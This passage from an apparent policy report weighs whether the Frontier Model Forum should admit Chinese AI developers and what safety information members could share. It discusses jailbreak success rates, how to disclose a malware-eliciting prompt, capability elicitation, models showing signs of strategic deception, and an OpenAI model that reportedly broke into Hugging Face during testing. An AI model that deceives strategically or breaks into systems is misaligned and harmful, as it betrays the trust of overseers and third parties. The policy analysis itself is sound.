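xAI does better than the Chinese companies on published guidelines. It has a risk management framework, and its documentation for Grok 4.1 reports tests on biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and deception. Its founder, Elon Musk, has often warned that AI could kill everyone. But the index's reviewers found no procedure connecting xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". If they are right, xAI probably fails the requirement for reviews that can delay a release.

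Mistral looks much more like the Chinese developers. It signed the Seoul commitments but still hasn't published a framework. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", though he worries about AI's influence on how people think and vote. The Forum wants members to acknowledge risks to both society and public safety, so Mistral would probably have more trouble than Z.ai meeting this criterion.

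The table gives a rough judgement of all six companies. "Unclear" means that the public evidence does not settle the matter.

| Criterion | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Moonshot | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Meets | Probably meets | Probably meets | Probably meets | Probably meets | Unclear |
| Acknowledges the risks | Meets | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Meets | Probably fails |
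| Published guidelines | Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Meets | Fails |
| Reviews that can delay a release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably fails | Unclear |
| Supports outside research | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Takes part and pays | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

All six companies in the table seem to fail at least one criterion. This could explain why none of them is a member, even without a rule against Chinese companies. But none is known to have applied, so the criteria may not be the reason. The Forum may also not have wanted to admit some of them, regardless of what they published.

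Z.ai comes closest of the Chinese developers to meeting the Forum's criteria. Its one clear failure is that it has not published a safety framework, but this would be easy to fix, and the company already promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. Export law would still complicate its membership, because the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek would also have to publish guidelines, and to say more plainly that their models could be dangerous.

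## The arguments for and against admitting Chinese developers

The case for admitting Chinese developers to the Frontier Model Forum depends on four premises:

1. Chinese models can cause harm beyond China.
2. The Forum's members have information that would reduce this harm.
3. They can share it without passing on dangerous or commercially valuable capabilities.
4. Membership is a better way to share it than publication or talks between governments.

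The first premise is easy to defend and the second is partly true, but the last two are hard to reconcile. Members could usually publish whatever information they could safely give a Chinese rival, and a developer can read the Forum's publications without joining it.

Writers on this subject seldom discuss the Forum itself. Triolo and Schaefer (2024) come closest in *China’s Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, where they noted that the Forum had no Chinese members and warned that excluding Chinese companies from discussions of AI safety would almost certainly be counterproductive, but they were discussing global rules for AI. Most of the other writers discuss cooperation between the American and Chinese governments, and none calls on the Forum to admit a Chinese company. Their arguments also need some adapting to companies, because a government may help a rival state for the sake of national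 security, while a company also has profits to protect.

### Harm beyond China

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that people could misuse a powerful model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) argues that the danger from Chinese models is especially acute. It cites US government tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from 2025, which accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard jailbreaks drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American ones.

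Chinese developers also release most of their models for anyone to download. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that users can modify such a model without the developer's knowledge, which makes it difficult to keep the original safeguards in place.

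Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* objects to treating Chinese open models as dangerous while accepting American ones, and calls this a "smokescreen for protectionism". It gives the example of an OpenAI model that, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use an American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as attempted hacking. The company then analysed the attack with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2.

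The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the premise, which requires only that Chinese models can cause harm abroad, not that they are more dangerous than American ones. If both countries' models are dangerous, developers in each can learn from the other's accidents.

### What the members know

Frontier Model Forum members already exchange warnings, and the Forum plans to develop safety resources too sensitive to publish. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) judged that the United States clearly led China in technical safety work. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that ways of testing for dangerous new capabilities are among the most valuable things the two countries could share.

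A sceptic could reply that Chinese developers mainly lack the motivation to use what is already known. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* states that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before releasing the weights of its V3.2 model. It proposes persuading the Chinese government to require companies to publish safety policies, which would not involve the Forum. The jailbreak results support the sceptic's view, because a developer whose models fail against standard attacks 94 percent of the time can improve them without a confidential list of new attacks.

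Much of what the members know may also be of little use for open models. Anthropic, for example, protects its Fable 5 model with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on their own computers can leave such a filter out. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem, so the Forum's members have no finished solution to share. Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, sees the two countries' interests converging on overseeing the most advanced open models. This shared interest is a better argument for joint research than for sending Chinese developers warnings about closed American models.

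There are two good replies to the sceptic. Membership could supply some of the missing motivation, because the Forum requires applicants to publish their safety guidelines before it admits them. Chinese expertise is also growing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of risk. Knight and Singer report that the lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several would engage in strategic deception. According to Singer, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

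American members could also learn from Chinese ones. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese companies have experience with a system that American policymakers were still debating. Sheehan thinks future safety breakthroughs could just as well come from China. The argument for admission is therefore strongest for a Chinese developer that already tests its models seriously and would act on a warning.

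### Sharing safety without sharing capability

Supporters of cooperation often cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides benefited from preventing an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

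Sheehan proposes a similar test for AI. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but the percentages are only an illustration. Nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale, so companies would have to judge each technique separately and could easily disagree.

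RAND makes the most thorough case against the premise. It identifies several ways in which safety work can help a competitor:

- Some techniques directly serve both purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and a developer can use it to instil democratic values or Communist Party ideology.
- A developer can repurpose a safety test. A test of a model's hacking skills can also help to train those skills.
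- Safety research can produce unexpected insights. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs.
- Safer systems may encourage riskier uses. A military might trust a more controllable model with tasks for which it is still too unreliable.

The last point also has a nuclear precedent. The United States did not share permissive action links with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

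One reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts that this is partly true but says that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. However, if the delay leaves a widely downloaded Chinese model without a useful safeguard for six months, Americans face the risk along with everyone else, and later improvements won't reach the copies that users have already saved.

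RAND therefore prefers non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. This is a cautious starting point, but "technical" is a broad category that includes both a working cyberattack and advice on how many testers to hire.

### Which kinds of information are safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues sort safety work more finely by asking whether cooperation could advance the most capable AI systems in general, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They apply these questions to four areas of research.

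They judge verification and shared protocols to be easier areas for rivals. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Shared protocols mostly record what all the participants already know. Shared infrastructure is harder because a computer cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous models. Evaluations are harder because some of them contain secret knowledge or show how to get the best performance out of a model.

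Each area has exceptions. Inspectors who verify a data centre's computing power might learn how its security works, and a partner could hide a back door in a jointly built verification tool. But rivals could safely cooperate on tests for false or biased answers.

Their paper concerns research between rival countries, not the Forum's exchanges. The table applies their questions to the kinds of information Forum members might share. The ratings are rough judgements.

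| Information | Could make a rival's model more capable | Could expose secrets or help an attacker | Reasonable limit for a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and forms for reporting incidents | Very unlikely | Low risk | Share fully |
| General design of a safety test | Unlikely | Low risk | Share fully |
| Filters and limits on how people use a model | Unlikely | Moderate risk | Share the approach, not the exact settings |
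| Working jailbreaks | Unlikely | High risk until fixed | Share after a fix |
| Identity and methods of suspected attackers | Unlikely | High risk | Decide case by case |
| Test sets for dangerous capabilities | Likely | High risk | Share results only |
| Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | Likely | High risk | Withhold |

Other writers draw similar boundaries. Knight and Singer would discuss filters and usage limits, which sit outside the model, but not safeguards that require access to its inner workings. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) thinks a group that includes the United States and China would suit incident-response standards. She would leave safety thresholds for frontier models to like-minded countries, because thresholds depend on values and risk tolerance.

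### A jailbreak, a test set and a test method

Suppose Google finds a prompt that makes its own model write malware, and the same prompt works on models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Google could tell Alibaba only that a flaw exists, rate its severity, describe the general type of attack, or share the complete prompt. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with partners, and the Forum has published its own, so a company could explain how urgent a problem is without revealing how to exploit it.

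Alibaba's engineers would benefit most from seeing the complete prompt. It would not make Alibaba's models more capable, so Google would risk little commercially. But someone at Alibaba could use it against American models that still have the flaw. Singer advises both countries not to explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, and sharing an unfixed jailbreak would come close to doing that. A reasonable compromise would be to send the notice immediately and the prompt after the American companies had fixed their models. If they found no reliable fix, they would have to keep the prompt secret indefinitely.

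A flaw that affects only Alibaba's model is simpler to handle, because Google could report it directly to Alibaba without going through the Forum. The practical obstacle is finding the right person to tell. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A Chinese developer could set one up immediately, without joining an industry body.

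The second example is a set of 500 questions, with expert answers, that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The answers might themselves be dangerous, and a developer that wanted its model to have this capability could use the questions to measure its progress. Even a well-meaning developer could spoil the test by training on it.

Members could avoid all three problems by keeping the test questions private and sharing only the results. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. For an open model, a member can download the weights, run the test and tell the developer the results, even if the developer isn't a member and hasn't given permission. Cooperation becomes valuable before release, when the developer can still fix a dangerous model or decide not to publish it.

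The third example is a method of safety evaluation that Knight and Singer call a wet-lab proxy study. People with different levels of expertise carry out harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Researchers measure whether those with help from an AI model work faster or more accurately than they could from published literature alone. An American company could explain how it recruits participants, secures the laboratory and chooses the tasks. A Chinese developer could then run the same study on its own model.

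Companies can also discuss red-teaming methods, such as using one model to attack another or testing an agent that browses the internet, without revealing the specific attacks that worked.

The most sensitive part of an evaluation is often the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers later built the instruction into their products. A testing technique can therefore become a commercial advantage. But if American companies withhold these techniques, a Chinese developer may underestimate what its model can do and release it with false confidence in its safety.

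The premise is true of methods, reporting forms and fixed flaws, but mostly false of unfixed jailbreaks, dangerous test sets and techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. This weakens the case for membership, because the Forum needs a confidential channel mainly for the second group.

### Publication and government talks as alternatives

The Forum already publishes much of its members' general knowledge. One technical report (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the safeguards that members use or are studying against weapons-related requests, advanced cyberattacks and models that act too independently. It also documents the safeguards' known limitations.

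For more sensitive subjects, most writers prefer a channel between governments. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander want it to be a regular exchange between technical experts in government agencies, with no bargaining over chips or market access. Sheehan would also use unofficial "Track II" meetings for less sensitive subjects. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body modelled on an agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. The body would agree on definitions, share information about risks, notify each side of incidents and review them afterwards. Industry representatives would sit in its subgroups, so companies could contribute without joining each other's organisations.

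In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) suggests starting with shared incident tracking and vulnerability reporting through technical research channels. His model is Cold War cooperation between American and Soviet laboratories on reactor safety and the protection of nuclear material. On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, also argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition.

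Supporters of membership can answer that governments move too slowly to deal with a serious security flaw that an engineer has just found, and that other disputes easily derail their talks. At the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent mainly diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. Xiao points out that the two governments then went more than two years without another dialogue. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says that past talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

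The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also warns against confusing information sharing with incident reporting and response, which serve different purposes. A government hotline might help after a Chinese or American model has caused an accident, but it isn't necessarily a good way to warn engineers about a weakness beforehand.

But politics would also affect a body made up of companies. Triolo and Schaefer reported that when the Chinese side tried to bring companies on US control lists into earlier dialogues, the private-sector part was cancelled. The Forum would face the same difficulty with Z.ai, which is on the Entity List.

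Membership therefore has a clear advantage only for sharing urgent technical information that is unsuitable for publication but that members could tolerate a Chinese rival seeing. The best example is information about flaws that members have just fixed and that probably affect Chinese models too. Such information may be valuable, but there is little of it, and a company could receive these warnings without full membership.

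### Duties to the Chinese state

Even if a Chinese developer were trustworthy, its government might demand that it hand over what it had learned. Singer observed in 2025 that Chinese companies have more explicit connections to their government than Western ones, and that industry initiatives in China typically follow government priorities. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its 2021 rules on network products require companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. It is unclear whether a jailbreak would count as such a flaw, but a Chinese member might have to pass on a warning even if it had promised the Forum to keep it secret.

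A contract can't solve this problem, because the company would have to obey Chinese law first. It is safest to assume that anything a Chinese member receives could reach the Chinese government, so members would share only what they would be willing for that government to know. Sheehan's approach similarly doesn't depend on trust and favours techniques that Americans would want even an adversary to adopt. Under this rule, the Forum could still explain how to run a safety test, but not how to get past another member's safeguards.

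American companies also have to obey their government. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5. A Chinese company that relied on warnings from American members would risk the government stopping those warnings just as suddenly.

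### Distrust over copying

Accusations of adversarial distillation have made trust harder. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it in February 2026, according to FDD. In July, US officials alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable 5. Moonshot denied copying any model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably not influenced Kimi K3, because it came out only five weeks earlier.

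American companies don't need proof to be cautious. But the Forum could warn a Chinese developer about a flaw in widely used software without sharing how its members detect copying. It could also judge companies individually, since an accusation against Moonshot is a poor reason to reject a Chinese developer that nobody has accused.

The harder problem is that members themselves might stop separating the two subjects. A company that believes a rival is stealing its work will be reluctant to help that rival with anything, even when doing so would make the public safer.

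### Candour and cooperation with the US government

Admitting a Chinese developer could make the US government, as well as the existing members, more reluctant to share warnings. The Forum wants to build secure channels for companies and governments to share information about threats. US agencies would probably not use such a channel to describe a Chinese hacking operation if a Chinese company could read it.

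A separate channel for government information could reduce this problem. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which companies could exchange warnings with each other and the government. FDD reported that the centre still had no timetable in February 2026. If it opened, American companies could send their most sensitive warnings there and use the Forum for information they were willing to share more widely.

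Companies can also form their own restricted groups. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to help organisations find and fix weaknesses in their software, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries without including a Chinese institution. Anthropic also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

However, all the Forum's useful work might move to a restricted group. If members sent every serious warning through the government's centre or Project Glasswing instead, admitting a Chinese company to the Forum would look like cooperation but make hardly any difference to safety.

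### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals as automatically illegal, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The Act also covers trade with foreign countries, so the same basic test would apply if a Chinese company joined the Forum.

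Sharing safety information is usually easy to defend under antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says that testing each other's models or sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns. But companies have to be careful about what else they reveal. If OpenAI tells Google about a jailbreak and adds that the problem will delay its next model by three weeks, it may be giving a competitor commercially sensitive information. If the two then agree to delay their models, a court could see that as an illegal restriction of output, even if their motive was safety.

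Several existing rules offer partial protection:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 ensures that courts apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit their liability to the actual damage instead of three times that amount. The Act does not protect agreements to restrict output or divide markets.
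- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. It would fit a warning about hackers better than a test for biological risks.
- In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break competition law. FDD notes that they made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices.

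The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies less certain about what was allowed. Felstead favours a specific exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted one. An exemption would protect this sharing but would not require the Forum to admit anyone.

Excluding a competitor raises a different legal problem, because a joint decision by the Forum's members to reject an applicant is an agreement between rivals. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news agency whose bylaws made it harder for its members' competitors to join. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court held that expelling a company from a buying cooperative was not automatically illegal. The Court said harm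 should be presumed only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something rivals need to compete.

A Chinese developer would probably struggle to win such a case today. Moonshot is not known to be a member of the Forum, yet its Kimi K3 model scored near the top of industry benchmarks, so the Forum's warnings don't seem essential for competing. The Forum could defend a rejection more easily if it applied its published criteria equally to every applicant and gave a specific security reason. Emails in which members complained about the applicant's low prices would make the defence much harder.

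The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a greater legal risk. If customers or regulators began to require approval from its auditors, a developer without access to certification might lose much of its market. The founding companies would then need clear rules for certifying competitors, including Chinese ones, even if they kept those competitors off the board.

### Arrangements short of membership

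In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to test voluntary information sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies. It didn't name any companies or rule out any country. A Western company such as Mistral would be a politically easier first partner, but the Forum could later include a Chinese developer. It might begin by sharing only warnings about flaws that have already been fixed, then check after six months whether the developer has acted on the warnings and whether any have leaked. Members could also send each recipient a slightly different version of a warning to trace any leak to its source.

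Supporters can justify such a pilot without the fourth premise, that membership is better than every alternative, if they show that some information is worth sending before publication and is safe enough for an outside company to see.

A Chinese developer with observer status would get even less. Like an observer at MLCommons, it would have no vote. It could attend selected meetings and comment on drafts, but it would have no access to the confidential channel or the sensitive information shared there, so the third premise would be almost irrelevant. The Forum would, however, have to offer observers more than they could get from its publications. For example, an engineer from Alibaba could ask why an evaluation had failed, which a published report may not explain.

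Under tiered access, the information a company received would depend on how much the others trusted it. All participants might get testing methods and incident forms, a middle group might also get fixed flaws, and only full members would see working jailbreaks. Supporters would then have to defend the third premise only for the contents of each tier, not for everything the Forum shares. The main drawback is that someone would have to classify every warning, which could delay the urgent ones. A Chinese company might also reject a permanently lower status, especially if it had to pay for it.

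A neutral intermediary would be the most ambitious arrangement. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risk management with both countries. Just Security favours a technical international agency whose assessments all governments would accept, and would invite China to help build it. Such an agency could hold the members' biological test set, run it on an unreleased Chinese model and send the results only to the developer. This would keep the questions from the Chinese company and the model from the American companies. Supporters could therefore drop the third and fourth premises, but they would still have to show that Chinese models can cause harm abroad and that the members' tests would help to reduce it.

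Both sides would have to trust the intermediary with valuable secrets, which may be difficult to arrange. Triolo and Schaefer thought in 2024 that Beijing was unlikely to let its companies take part in tests of advanced models overseen by the United States or Britain. Singapore might be more acceptable, since its AI Verify Foundation has already worked with MLCommons on safety tests in Chinese.

The intermediary would also need to limit what happened after a model failed a test. Felstead examines a proposal for one auditor to test every developer's models and for all developers to pause some of their work if one model failed. He warns that this could look like a joint restriction of output. The legal risk would be much smaller if the intermediary reported only to the developer concerned and each company decided for itself whether to delay a release.
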